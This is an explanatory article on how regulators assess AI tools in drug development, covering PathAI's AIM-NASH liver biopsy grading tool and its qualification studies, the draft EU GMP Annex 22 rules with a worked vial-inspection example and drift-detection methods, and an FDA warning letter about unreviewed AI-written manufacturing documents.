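A one-point difference in a grade can decide whether a patient enters a trial or counts as having improved. Many trials admit only patients whose first three grades are each at least 1 and total at least 4, and whose fibrosis is at stage 2 or 3. A drug counts as working if, in enough patients, fibrosis improves by at least one stage or the disease "resolves", which requires a ballooning grade of 0 and an inflammation grade of 0 or 1. Pathologists often disagree about these grades. PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023) cites a study in which experts marked about a hundred possibly ballooned cells on one slide and agreed unanimously on only one.

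PathAI, a Boston company, built a tool called AIM-NASH to make the grading more consistent. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) accepts the tool for use in trials. The FDA qualified it in December 2025, more than five years after PathAI first filed with the agency. Once an agency has qualified a tool, any drug company can use it within the agreed context of use without validating it from scratch.

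The European context of use allows AIM-NASH only to help a single central pathologist decide who enters a phase 2 or phase 3 MASH trial and measure how patients respond. The pathologist must accept or reject each grade, and the laboratory must scan the slides with an Aperio AT2 scanner. PathAI had proposed "an aid to the pathologist", and the agency asked it to specify which pathologist and which trials.

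### From pixels to a grade

AIM-NASH works in three stages:

1. Image networks label every pixel of the scanned slide as fat, inflammation, ballooned cell, scar tissue or something else. PathAI trained them on about 500,000 small image patches, using 116,346 markings by 76 pathologists.
2. The software colours the pixels by label. This coloured map is the overlay, which the pathologist can switch on and off.
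3. The software converts the labels into a graph, and graph neural networks, like those that chemists use for molecules, turn it into grades for the whole slide. PathAI trained these networks on grades from ten pathologists.

The ten pathologists had different grading habits, so the networks learned a separate correction for each of them:

$$\text{grade from pathologist } p \approx s(x) + b_p$$

Here $s(x)$ is the network's estimate for slide $x$, and $b_p$ is positive for a pathologist who tends to grade high. In a trial, the tool drops $b_p$ and reports only $s(x)$, which removes the differences in how high the ten pathologists tend to grade. If all ten tended to grade fibrosis too high, $s(x)$ would also be too high, and no one could detect the error from their grades.

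The graph networks produce the grade from the overlay's labels, whereas a Grad-CAM heat map is a post-hoc explanation. If the image network misses a patch of scar tissue, the patch can't count towards the fibrosis stage, and a pathologist can see the omission in the overlay.

The last stage remains unexplained. Suppose the overlay shows twelve ballooned cells and the tool gives a ballooning grade of 2. The pathologist can check the cells, but can't find out why their number and arrangement led to a grade of 2 rather than 1. An engineer could investigate by deleting some of the labels and running the graph network again. The European Medicines Agency reports no such experiment in its opinion.

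### Checking the overlay

PathAI tested the overlay on square frames of tissue, each half a millimetre wide, from the slides of four completed trials. The algorithm preselected a pool of frames, and a pathologist who could not see the overlay chose 160 for each feature. Three liver pathologists then judged whether the overlay had missed too much or coloured too much.

For fat and scar tissue, the overlay passed the first check if it missed no more than 10% of the frame's area. For ballooning and inflammation, it had to show enough for a correct grade. The overlay passed the second check if it wrongly coloured no more than 20% of the frame. PathAI required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for each success rate to exceed 85%.

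| Overlay | Did not miss too much (95% interval) | Did not colour too much (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 96% (93–98) | 100% (98–100) |
| Lobular inflammation | 94% (92–96) | 99% (98–100) |
| Ballooning | 87% (83–91) | 92% (90–94) |
| Fibrosis | 97% (95–99) | 100% (99–100) |

The overlays for artefacts, such as flaws in the slide or scan, also passed both checks. The overlays for ballooning failed the first check. Two of the pathologists put their success rate at 96% and 94%, but the third put it at 72% because that pathologist counted a group of cells as ballooned when the other two and the model did not. All three pathologists saw ballooning in only 55% of the frames where at least one of them saw it.

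The European Medicines Agency concluded that the study had formally failed. It accepted the overlay anyway, because pathologists are known to disagree about ballooning and would examine the slide themselves. That seems reasonable, since no overlay can satisfy three experts who disagree about which cells are ballooned.

The 92% for ballooning in the second check is less reassuring than it looks. A fifth of a frame is 50,000 square microns, enough room for dozens of liver cells, so the overlay could mark many healthy cells as ballooned and still pass. PathAI acknowledged the underlying problem that pathologists usually assess ballooning and inflammation by number, not area.

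### Agreement with a panel

To judge the grades themselves, PathAI needed a reference. Two expert liver pathologists graded each slide, and a third broke ties. PathAI then measured agreement with this panel by weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} |i-j|\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} |i-j|\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of slides to which one reader gave grade $i$ and the other grade $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two readers' grades were unrelated. A disagreement of two grades counts twice as much as a disagreement of one. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

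The accuracy study tested the tool alone on 607 samples. The clinical validation tested the full procedure, in which a pathologist reviews the tool's grades, on 1,501 cases. In both studies, individual pathologists also graded the slides by hand. The table gives each one's agreement with the panel.

| Feature | Accuracy study: tool alone | Accuracy study: by hand | Clinical validation: pathologist with tool | Clinical validation: tool alone | Clinical validation: by hand |
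|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.679 | 0.724 | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.674 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.412 | 0.402 | 0.419 | 0.416 | 0.297 |
| Ballooning | 0.597 | 0.430 | 0.563 | 0.562 | 0.414 |
| Fibrosis | 0.654 | 0.630 | 0.653 | 0.636 | 0.645 |

The agency had accepted in advance that the tool could fall short of individual pathologists by up to 0.1. In the accuracy study, the tool did much better than the pathologists on ballooning (0.597 against 0.430) and about as well on inflammation and fibrosis. It did slightly worse on steatosis, where the 95% interval for the shortfall reached 0.095, just inside the limit.

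In the clinical validation, the tool also outperformed individual pathologists on inflammation. Its kappa had barely changed since the accuracy study, while theirs had fallen from 0.402 to 0.297. The agency asked whether the tool had done better only because the pathologists had done worse. PathAI replied with the raw percentage of matching grades, and the agency accepted the reply. That percentage had fallen only from 56.4% to 54.1% for the pathologists and had risen from 57.0% to 63.5% for the tool with a pathologist.

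Comparing the tool with the panel of three readers it is meant to replace is a harder test. At the agency's request, PathAI combined the individual pathologists' grades into a second panel, taking the majority grade or, if all three differed, the middle one. This second panel agreed with the reference better than a pathologist using AIM-NASH did on steatosis (0.743 against 0.676) and fibrosis (0.719 against 0.655), and slightly better on inflammation. The pathologist using the tool did better on ballooning (0.563 against 0.522). All the differences were within 0.1, and the agency found the result reassuring. On these figures, though, a drug company that replaces its panel with a pathologist using the tool loses some accuracy on steatosis and fibrosis.

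AIM-NASH grades more consistently than pathologists do. It gives the same grades every time it runs on the same image. When one laboratory rescanned the slides on different days, 93% to 96% of the grades matched, depending on the feature. Across three laboratories, 85% to 91% matched. Pairs of pathologists grading by hand matched on only 45% to 70%. All three laboratories used the same model of scanner, yet agreement between them was reliably above PathAI's 85% target only for ballooning. PathAI advised trial organisers to standardise staining and scanning as far as possible.

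Drug companies have also used AIM-NASH to regrade slides from finished trials, without a pathologist's review. In FALCON 1, a trial of pegbelfermin, the tool's grades showed a statistically significant benefit on the main measure but the original pathologist's did not, and nobody knows which were right. In a trial of semaglutide in patients with cirrhosis, regrading cut the share of placebo patients with improved steatosis from 33% to 4%. The European Medicines Agency noted that regrading made some results look better and others worse, and saw no sign of systematic bias.

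### When a pathologist can overrule the tool

A pathologist who uses AIM-NASH first checks whether the sample is good enough to grade and whether it shows signs of any other disease. The pathologist then reviews the tool's four grades. If the pathologist's own grade is the same or differs by one point, the tool's grade stands. If it differs by two points or more, the pathologist rejects the tool's grade and a second pathologist looks at the slide. If the two pathologists can't agree, the first pathologist's grade is final.

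PathAI defends this rule by arguing that unrestricted corrections would bring back the inconsistency the tool is meant to remove. It also points to enrolment bias, the tendency of pathologists to grade borderline slides so that a patient qualifies for the trial. A fixed algorithm grades a slide the same way even when the trial is short of patients.

But one point is also the size of the effect that trials look for. If a pathologist sees fibrosis improve from stage 3 to stage 2 and the tool gives 3 both times, the trial records no improvement. The rule is stricter still for ballooning. That scale has only three grades, 0 to 2, so a 1 from the tool is never more than one point from the pathologist's grade, and the pathologist can reject it only by finding fault with the sample. If the pathologist sees no ballooning but the tool gives a 1, the patient's ballooning does not count as resolved.

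In the clinical validation, one-point disagreements occurred in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and two-point disagreements in fewer than 2%. The pathologists could therefore change very little. This helps to explain why the tool scored almost the same with and without them, and why agreement between pathologists who used it was near-perfect.

The agency noticed that review by a pathologist seemed to make no difference and asked PathAI to justify the review with data. PathAI answered by citing the risk that a future trial might involve a new kind of drug or a different staining method. It added that a pathologist can confirm the diagnosis and notice other findings, which the algorithm is not trained to do. Elsewhere, PathAI said that AIM-NASH always returns a grade if there is tissue on the slide, although blurred images prevented a grade on seven slides in the clinical validation.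 The pathologist's main role is therefore to detect anomalies.

### Forty-six questions

The agency sent PathAI 39 questions in October 2023 and seven more in January 2024. Most were about performance, test data and changes to the software, and at most three were about explanation.

The agency asked early on about rare classes. Only 3.6%, 4.5% and 7.7% of the slides used to train the image networks for fibrosis came from patients at stages 0, 1 and 2. PathAI replied that trials enrol few such patients, and that it had compensated by training on altered copies of slides and by sampling rare grades more often when training the scoring networks. The agency then asked for results at each stage.

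Those results appear in the second document, also called PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response*. Pathologists using the tool agreed with the panel on 35% of the 170 slides it put at stage 1, while pathologists working by hand agreed on 60%. The pathologists using the tool put 34 of the slides at stage 0, 62 at stage 2 and 15 at stage 3. Many trials require patients to be at stage 2 or above, so using the tool could lead them to admit patients whom a panel would turn away.

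To test whether this would distort a trial's outcome, PathAI compared biopsies from before and after treatment in two trials. Pathologists using the tool found that fibrosis improved in 24.4% of patients. The panel found improvement in 21.2%, and individual pathologists found it in 24.4% on average. This suggests that the tool does not hide improvement. But the trials had selected patients using grades made by hand, and PathAI acknowledged that the analysis left out people whom only the tool would have admitted.

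The agency also objected that PathAI had analysed only slides with complete grades. PathAI filled in the missing grades under several assumptions. Under the one least favourable to the tool, each of the tool's missing grades was as far from the panel's as possible, and each individual pathologist's missing grades matched the panel's exactly. The tool stayed within the 0.1 limit for every feature except steatosis in the accuracy study, where the result was borderline (p = 0.052).

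In the clinical validation, pathologists rated the overlay's usefulness from 1 to 5. They called it useful or very useful about 35% of the time for steatosis and fibrosis, 38% for inflammation and 44% for ballooning, and were neutral in 40% to 50% of cases. The agency called this "rather unconvincing". PathAI replied that pathologists with the tool had outperformed those without it on ballooning, and that users could switch the overlay off. The ballooning result is weak evidence for the overlay, because the tool did just as well without a pathologist (0.562 against 0.563). The ratings also don't show whether a display helps anyone catch a wrong output, which researchers have studied more directly with chest X-rays.

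The agency also suggested that PathAI might add "explainability measures" to its software. PathAI pointed to its instructions for use, which describe the overlay, the grades and how to accept or reject them. The subject did not come up again in the seven later questions.

There is a good case for these priorities, because the pathologist can judge the tissue directly on the screen, and a better explanation of the graph network would not by itself make any grade more accurate. Still, PathAI could measure how often the tool assigned stage 1 slides to another stage and name the shortage of examples as a likely cause, but neither the overlay nor the grades show what in the tissue caused the network to assign stage 2.

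### A locked model

The qualification covers one locked version of AIM-NASH, which PathAI no longer trains on new data. PathAI stores the networks' structure and weights under unique identifiers and keeps a frozen copy of the software environment, so it can rerun the model on an old slide and confirm the result. An auditor can therefore establish which model produced a grade, even without knowing why the model gave that grade.

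Software still changes, and the agency asked twice who would notice if many small changes added up to a large one. In 2023 PathAI said that the pathologist's involvement would help, which was a weak answer because the pathologist can rarely overrule the tool. PathAI gave a better answer in 2024, saying that its procedure requires staff to assess each proposed change together with all the changes since the last submission to a regulator.

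The European Medicines Agency has no procedure for amending a qualification. A drug company that uses AIM-NASH must therefore document every change to the tool, including minor ones, when it applies to sell the drug. Major changes may require PathAI to qualify the tool again.

A locked model can still drift, becoming less accurate as scanners, laboratory methods and patients change. PathAI plans to collect new cases from trials, compare the tool's grades with those of a panel, and track how often they differ by one or two points. It will collect extra cases at fibrosis stages 0 and 1. The monitoring reports go into the same drug applications. Comparing grades with a panel's is the right check because counting rejections alone would miss any drift of a single point. The agency still warned that PathAI's procedures might not fully cover this kind of decline, and that nobody yet has a satisfactory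 way to manage it.

### The FDA's seven steps and the joint principles

In January 2025, near the end of the European review, the FDA published draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. It sets out seven steps for showing that a model's output is credible enough for a particular use. PathAI designed its studies before the draft appeared, but they fit the steps fairly well.

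| FDA step | The equivalent for AIM-NASH |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | How severe is the disease in this biopsy? |
| 2. Define the context of use | One central pathologist reviews the tool's grades in a MASH trial |
| 3. Assess the risk | A wrong grade can admit the wrong patient or misjudge a drug, and the pathologist can rarely change it |
| 4. Plan how to establish credibility | Study protocols, with the 0.1 limit and the 85% targets |
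| 5. Carry out the plan | The overlay study, the accuracy study and the clinical validation |
| 6. Document the results and any deviations | Study reports, including the failed target for the ballooning overlay |
| 7. Decide whether the model is adequate | Qualification of the locked version |

Step 3 affects how much evidence a company needs more than any other step. The FDA defines risk by how much the model's output influences the decision compared with other evidence, and how serious a wrong decision would be. Under this definition, the two-point rule increases AIM-NASH's risk because it gives the tool's grade more weight than the pathologist's in most disagreements. Letting the pathologist correct any grade would reduce the tool's influence but make grading less consistent.

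None of the seven steps requires companies to explain individual outputs. The FDA recognises that it can be hard to tell how a complex model reaches its conclusions, and its main remedy is for companies to describe in detail how they built and tested the model.

The two agencies took a similar approach in January 2026, when they jointly published ten principles of good AI practice in drug development. Context of use, risk-proportionate performance testing and life cycle management each have their own principle, but explainability is mentioned only as one consideration in model design, alongside predictive performance, and as part of the information developers should give users. The principles are broad and non-binding, and they would not clearly require PathAI to explain how its graph networks turn an overlay into a grade.

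## Production: the draft European rules for AI in medicine factories

A pathologist looks at every biopsy that AIM-NASH grades, but a camera in a medicine factory may inspect 100,000 vials in one production run, too many for anyone to check each decision. Manufacturers that sell in the European Union have to follow its rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP), and in July 2025 regulators published a draft addition to those rules on AI, *Annex 22*. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of national medicines inspectorates, prepared the text with the European Medicines Agency.

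The draft is six pages long and covers AI models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must stop learning once they are in use (static) and always give identical outputs for identical inputs (deterministic). Under the draft, manufacturers should not use large language models or other generative AI for critical tasks.

### Testing a vial camera

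A hypothetical system photographs filled vials. A neural network gives each image a score from 0 to 1 for "defective", and the system rejects any vial whose image scores above 0.5.

Under the draft, the company first describes the images the camera will take, including rare variations, much as a chemist states a model's applicability domain. It divides the vials into subgroups, for instance by type of defect. An expert in the process approves the description and the pass marks before testing starts. The developers must never have had access to the test images. The company normally can't reuse a training vial in the final test, even with a new photograph, because the network might recognise that vial.

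Suppose the camera passes with a sensitivity of 99% (it rejects 99% of defective vials) and a specificity of 99% (it accepts 99% of sound ones). Suppose also that 100 vials in a run of 100,000 are defective.

| | Camera rejects | Camera accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Sound | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 9% of the rejected vials are defective, because sound vials are so common that the 1% rejected by mistake outnumber all the defective ones ten to one. Overall accuracy is a useless measure here, since the camera is right 99% of the time but a machine that accepted every vial would be right 99.9% of the time. The draft's suggested measures include sensitivity, specificity and a table like this one.

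The test set must also be large enough. If the company tests 100 defective vials and the camera catches 99, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 94.6% to almost 100%. If those 100 vials include ten types of defect, with ten vials of each, catching all ten vials of one type is still compatible with a true sensitivity of 70% for that type.

The model's pass marks must be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that this is difficult because most organisations have never measured how often their human inspectors are wrong. The company would have to test its inspectors on the same vials before it could say whether 99% was an improvement.

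### Reviewing the features

Under section 8 of the draft, on explainability, the system should record during testing which features contributed to each decision, such as a rejection. "Where applicable", the company should use feature attribution methods such as SHAP or LIME, or visual tools such as heat maps. Someone then reviews the features, as closely as the risk warrants, before the company approves the test results.

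A heat map can help catch a serious mistake. Suppose that workers handled the defective training vials more often than the sound ones and left fingerprints on the necks. The network may learn to look for fingerprints. If the test vials came from the same collection, the network would pass the test, and the problem would not show in its accuracy figures. It would show in a heat map that highlighted the neck of a vial with a crack in its base.

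A heat map that highlights the crack is weaker evidence. An attribution can fit more than one rule, as it did for the two models with identical SHAP scores, so the network might need both the crack and a fingerprint before it rejects a vial. Researchers have tested whether explanations are faithful on chest X-rays, but the draft doesn't require the company to run such a test. A reviewer who approves the features because they make sense has checked only that they are plausible. To test faithfulness, the company could wipe the fingerprint off the neck, photograph the vial again and see whether the score changes, or digitally erase the crack from the image.

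Section 8 covers testing, not daily production, so a company may have no heat map to show if an inspector asks in June why the camera rejected a certain vial in March. The company can still generate one if it has kept the image, because a static, deterministic model will make the same decision on the same image.

### Confidence scores and "undecided"

Section 9 says the system should log a confidence score for each test result where applicable, and the company should set a suitable threshold. If confidence is very low, the company should consider having the model return "undecided" instead of a decision.

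For the vial camera, this means replacing the single cut-off with two. The machine now accepts vials that score 0.1 or less, rejects those that score 0.9 or more and sends the rest to a human inspector. Suppose that 2,000 vials fall in between:

- 900 of the 999 sound vials that the camera would have rejected
- 9 of the 99 defective vials that it would have rejected
- 1,091 sound vials that it would have accepted

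The machine now rejects only 189 vials by itself, 90 of them defective, so about half of its rejections are correct. The inspector has to find 9 defective vials among 2,000. But if the one defective vial the camera missed had a score of 0.02, the machine still accepts it, because the "undecided" outcome helps only with mistakes the model makes with low confidence.

The thresholds also depend on what the scores mean, which the company can check by grouping the test vials by score and counting how many in each group were defective. If nine out of ten vials with scores near 0.9 were defective, the scores look well calibrated. But test sets usually contain a much higher share of defective vials than production does, because companies need enough of them to measure sensitivity.

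Say that half the test vials were defective. A score of 0.9 then means that such an image is nine times as common among defective vials as among sound ones. In production, the odds that any given vial is defective are 100 to 99,900, or about 1 to 999. The score multiplies those odds by nine:

$$\frac{1}{999}\times 9 \approx 0.009$$

Fewer than 1% of the production vials with that score would be defective, even though the images within each group look the same as in the test. A company that read the score as "90% likely to be defective" would overestimate the chance of a defect by a factor of about a hundred.

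### Vials unlike any in the training data

Like the cat-and-dog classifier, the vial camera has no "neither" option for, say, a photograph of an empty conveyor belt. A separate novelty score can catch such images by measuring how far an input lies from the training data. One common version uses the list of numbers $h(x)$ that the network computes for image $x$ just before its final score:

$$d(x)^2 = (h(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu)$$

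Here $\mu$ is the average of those lists over the training images, and $\Sigma$ is the matrix describing how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. If each list held only one number, such as brightness, the score would be the number of standard deviations from the average. For example, if training vials have an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 4, a vial at 116 gets a novelty score of 4.

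Another version uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. An autoencoder trained only on images of ordinary vials tends to rebuild images of unusual vials badly, so the size of the error can serve as the novelty score.

The company then needs a limit for the novelty score. Factories have long used the three-sigma rule, which raises an alarm when a measurement is more than three standard deviations from its average. If the scores of ordinary vials follow a bell curve, 0.135% of them will exceed the upper limit by chance, or 135 in a run of 100,000. That is more than the number of defective vials. Real novelty scores are often lopsided, so the company should count the flags on ordinary vials instead of relying on the bell curve.

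A flag shows that a vial is unusual, but not why. The formula reduces hundreds of numbers to one distance from the average, so very different vials can get the same score. A vial made of slightly greener glass might score the same as one photographed through a dirty lens, though neither is necessarily defective. A hairline crack may change so few pixels that the vial still gets an ordinary novelty score. To find the reason for a flag, someone has to look at the vial, the image and the camera.

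### From single vials to drift

The company can also detect drift by tracking the same score over time. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) applied the three-sigma rule to the scores of single medical images, and then to each day's average score to detect an increase in images of the wrong kind.

The average of $n$ independent scores has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the average for 100,000 vials varies about 316 times less than a single score. The alarm could therefore go off over a change too small to matter. Vials from the same day also share a lamp and a batch of glass, so their scores aren't independent. It is safer to work out the normal variation from past daily averages.

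A slow change can stay under a three-sigma limit for months. The same researchers also used a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

Here, $z_t$ is how many standard deviations day $t$'s average lies above normal, and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when $C_t$ passes a limit $h$. If the daily average rises by half a standard deviation and stays there, CUSUM with $k = 0.25$ and $h = 8$ takes about a month on average to raise the alarm, while the three-sigma rule takes more than five months. With no drift, either rule gives a false alarm about once every two years.

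Averages can miss a change in the shape of the data. If half the vials become brighter and half become darker, the average brightness can stay the same. Tests that compare whole distributions can catch this. One is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares one variable at a time. For every possible value, it compares the share of old and new cases that fall below that value, and takes the largest gap.

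For long lists of numbers, researchers often use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, computed an approximation to it as follows:

1. Take 200 reference images and 200 recent ones, and pass each image's list of numbers through 256 fixed random functions, $\varphi$. These pick up differences in the shape of the data as well as in its average.
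2. Average the results within each group and compute the squared distance between the two averages, $D = \lVert \overline{\varphi}_{\text{old}} - \overline{\varphi}_{\text{new}} \rVert^2$.
3. Mix all 400 images, split them at random into two groups of 200 and compute the distance again. Do this 999 times.
4. Count the random splits, $b$, whose distance is at least $D$. The p-value is $(1+b)/1000$.

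If the old and new images come from the same source, the real split between them should look like a random split. A p-value below 0.05 therefore counts as an alarm. A factory that ran this test daily on unchanged vials would get a false alarm about once every 20 days.

### Experiments on drift alarms

Most published experiments on drift in images come from hospitals, where a new scanner or disease can change the images much as a new lamp or defect would in a factory. *CheXstray* (2022), an early example, calculated a drift score for chest X-rays from patient details, image metadata and pixel statistics, without using correct answers. In tests with simulated drift, the score correlated with methods that did use them.

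*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays, taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, and a classifier that looks for 14 findings. When COVID-19 arrived, the X-rays changed in ways that were obvious to radiologists, but the classifier's AUROC, the chance that it scores an image with a finding above one without it, hardly changed. An MMD test on the images and the classifier's outputs detected the change in the X-rays, but with a delay.

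The stable AUROC is limited reassurance. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUROC could stay level however the classifier handled the new disease. The same problem would arise with a vial camera if a new kind of defect appeared and the company kept testing the camera only on the old kinds.

Kore and colleagues also changed the mix of patients artificially. The test detected the change when they added 5% more patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients aged 65 and over it did so only when they added 30%, and the researchers could not explain the difference. With 4,000 images in each group, the test detected a 40% increase in men, but with 500 images it never came close to detecting it. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. A vial line produces that many images in a fraction of one run, so alarms over trivial changes are a more likely problem in a factory than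 a shortage of images.

Equipment changes can be easier to detect. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that helps staff check feeding tubes on X-rays. A procedure that included a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a p-value of 0.41 without drift and less than 0.001 when the images came from another manufacturer's equipment. The model was also less accurate on those images.

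But an alarm and a loss of accuracy do not always go together, and Badea and colleagues designed an experiment to separate them. The last step of their chest X-ray networks is a simple formula, $z = Wh + b$, which turns an internal list of 1,024 numbers, $h$, into the outputs $z$. Because there are many more internal numbers than outputs, some changes to $h$ cancel out completely. If a change $\delta$ satisfies $W\delta = 0$, then

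$$W(h+\delta)+b = Wh+b$$

and every output stays the same. The researchers made six such changes of different sizes across two networks. A drift test on the internal numbers raised the alarm all six times, and one on the outputs never did. The alarms were correct in that the data had changed, but no prediction was any different.

The researchers then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and changes in brightness. The test on the internal numbers flagged a change in 97% of cases, and the test on the outputs did so in 52%. For a typical alteration, about 87% of the change in the internal numbers had no effect on the five outputs they were studying.

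In a second experiment with two other types of network, monitoring only the outputs would have been the right choice. When the researchers shifted the outputs directly, by the larger of the amounts they tried, the predictions got worse and only the test on the outputs detected the change. But the best warning depended on the kind of harm they measured. The shift in the average predicted probability was the best guide to how much less accurate the probabilities had become, but a poor guide to the loss in AUROC, for which the MMD test on the internal numbers did best.

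The alterations were artificial, and the two main networks missed the quality threshold that the researchers had set in advance. Neither limitation affects the six false alarms, which follow from the algebra. Kore and colleagues found no reliable automatic way to identify the cause of a drift, and they warn that statisticians dispute the use of SHAP values to do so.

### Changes on the line

Section 10 of the draft covers the camera once it is in use. The company should assess every change to the model, the system around it or the process, including changes to the vials themselves, and justify any decision not to retest. It should guard against unauthorised changes, monitor the model's performance and separately monitor whether the inputs still fall within the range it was tested for. Badea and colleagues' results support keeping those last two checks apart. For the vial camera, they would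 probably work out like this:

| Event | Input drift alarm | Check on vials with known answers |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp dims and hides fine cracks | Yes, in time | Performance falls |
| A new supplier's glass is greener, but cracks are just as visible | Yes | No change |
| The company starts to count scratches as defects | No | Performance falls, once experts relabel the vials |
| A new type of defect appears in a few vials | Probably not | No change until someone adds the new type |

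The camera's performance is hard to check because defects are rare. If its sensitivity falls from 99% to 90%, so that it misses ten defective vials per run, an inspector who rechecks 1,000 accepted vials has only about a one in ten chance of finding any of them. Sending 200 vials with known defects through the machine is a far better test, because the camera would miss about 2 of them at 99% sensitivity and about 20 at 90%.

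Any sample used for checking must also reflect changes in production. Kore and colleagues make this point about patients, and it applies to vials too. Suppose the camera wrongly rejects 1% of sound vials from line A and 3% from line B, and the company draws 90% of its sample from line A because that line makes most of the vials. The sample gives a false rejection rate of 1.2%. If line B later makes 90% of the vials, the true rate rises to 2.8%, but a sample with the old mix will still give 1.2%.

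Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes a real failure of this kind in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A drug company used an AI tool to rate how serious manufacturing incidents were. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. When staff compared several months of ratings by site, they noticed that none of one site's incidents had been rated high-risk. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. If an incident report lacked words such as "sterile", the tool rated the incident low or medium, including some that should have been rated high-risk.

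Reviewers examining the tool's features at the original factory might well have approved its reliance on the word "sterile". Testing each site as a separate subgroup, or comparing the new site's reports with the training data, would have been more likely to reveal the problem. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site that wasn't in its training data.

The quality team's approvals didn't help because nobody could see the pattern by looking at one rating at a time. The draft allows a company to test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. In return, the company must keep records of the reviews and monitor the reviewer's training and consistency, as it would for any manual task. Depending on the risk, the reviewer may have to check every output. Bhandari expects companies to find this difficult because they have much more practice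 testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

### The draft after the consultation

The public consultation ran from July to October 2025. In February 2026, the European Medicines Agency (2026) told industry groups that it had received about 1,300 comments, was revising the text and expected to publish it by the end of the year. At the same meeting, the industry groups asked for permission to use generative AI in critical applications, subject to a strict risk assessment.

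In response to the request, the agency held a two-day workshop, which it announced in *Good manufacturing practice*. On 30 June 2026, experts gave their views in an open session, and on 1 July the drafting group discussed them in private. The agency wanted to know whether guardrails, meaning checks around a model that block or catch bad outputs, can reliably stop invented data from reaching production. It also asked how guardrails can keep working when the model changes, how much human oversight they still need, and whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of guardrails and oversight. The agency's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry associations as leading all six topics.

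Drapeau, who thinks the ban may not survive, explains why the rest of the draft would fit language models badly. A company can't prove that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. A high probability for the next word doesn't mean that the sentence is true, so there may be no usable score for deciding when to mark an output "undecided". The supplier may change the model without telling the customer, which makes change control impossible. A model's explanation of its reasoning also may not reflect how it produced the output.

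Random variation in the answers is perhaps the least serious of these problems. Drapeau notes that drug makers already validate biological tests that give slightly different results each time, by measuring the variation and setting limits on it. A developer can also make a language model more repeatable by having it always choose the most probable next word, but this would solve none of the other problems on Drapeau's list.

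The timetable has slipped. The agency's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on 16 June put publication in early 2027. That fits the inspectors' work plan, under which, according to Drapeau, they aim to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. GMP-Publishing reports that the agency's Brendan Cuddy told a 2026 industry conference in Copenhagen that the review of comments was complete. Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November, and the published text still excluded generative AI from critical uses.

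### A warning letter about AI-written documents

The United States has no equivalent of Annex 22, although two FDA employees serve on the annex's drafting group, according to ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers. The FDA has instead applied its existing manufacturing rules to a company that relied on AI. It sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), on 2 April to a small maker of homeopathic products in Livonia, Michigan. Inspectors had found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes.

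The owner told the inspectors that she had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and master production records, which are the instructions for making each product. Nobody had properly reviewed these documents. The company had also never validated its process, meaning it had not shown that the process reliably yields a product of the right quality. When the inspectors pointed this out, the owner replied that she hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent never told her.

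None of the tools in Annex 22 would have helped much. A heat map of the words that influenced one procedure would not have shown that another procedure was missing, and a well-written document might have had a low novelty score. Someone who knew the rules had to notice the omission. The FDA cited the company for failing to review the documents and said that if it resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output from an AI agent.

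BioSpace's *FDA's first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers* quotes a lawyer, James Boiani, who sees the case as traditional enforcement because the FDA has often penalised companies whose quality units failed to do their job. That seems right, since the company would have broken the same rules if an unqualified employee had written the documents.

The demand to review "any output" could still have wide effects. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against "Over-Reliance" on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) raises the questions of how much review is enough and whether a tool with a proven record would need less. The acting head of the FDA's drug centre, Michael Davis, has said that an expert in the quality unit must approve every AI recommendation before anyone acts on it. Applied literally to a vial camera, that rule would mean 100,000 approvals per run.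 The letter concerned documents, and the FDA has not said whether it would apply the same standard to a machine that sorts vials.

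## Chest X-rays: whether heat maps expose a wrong cue

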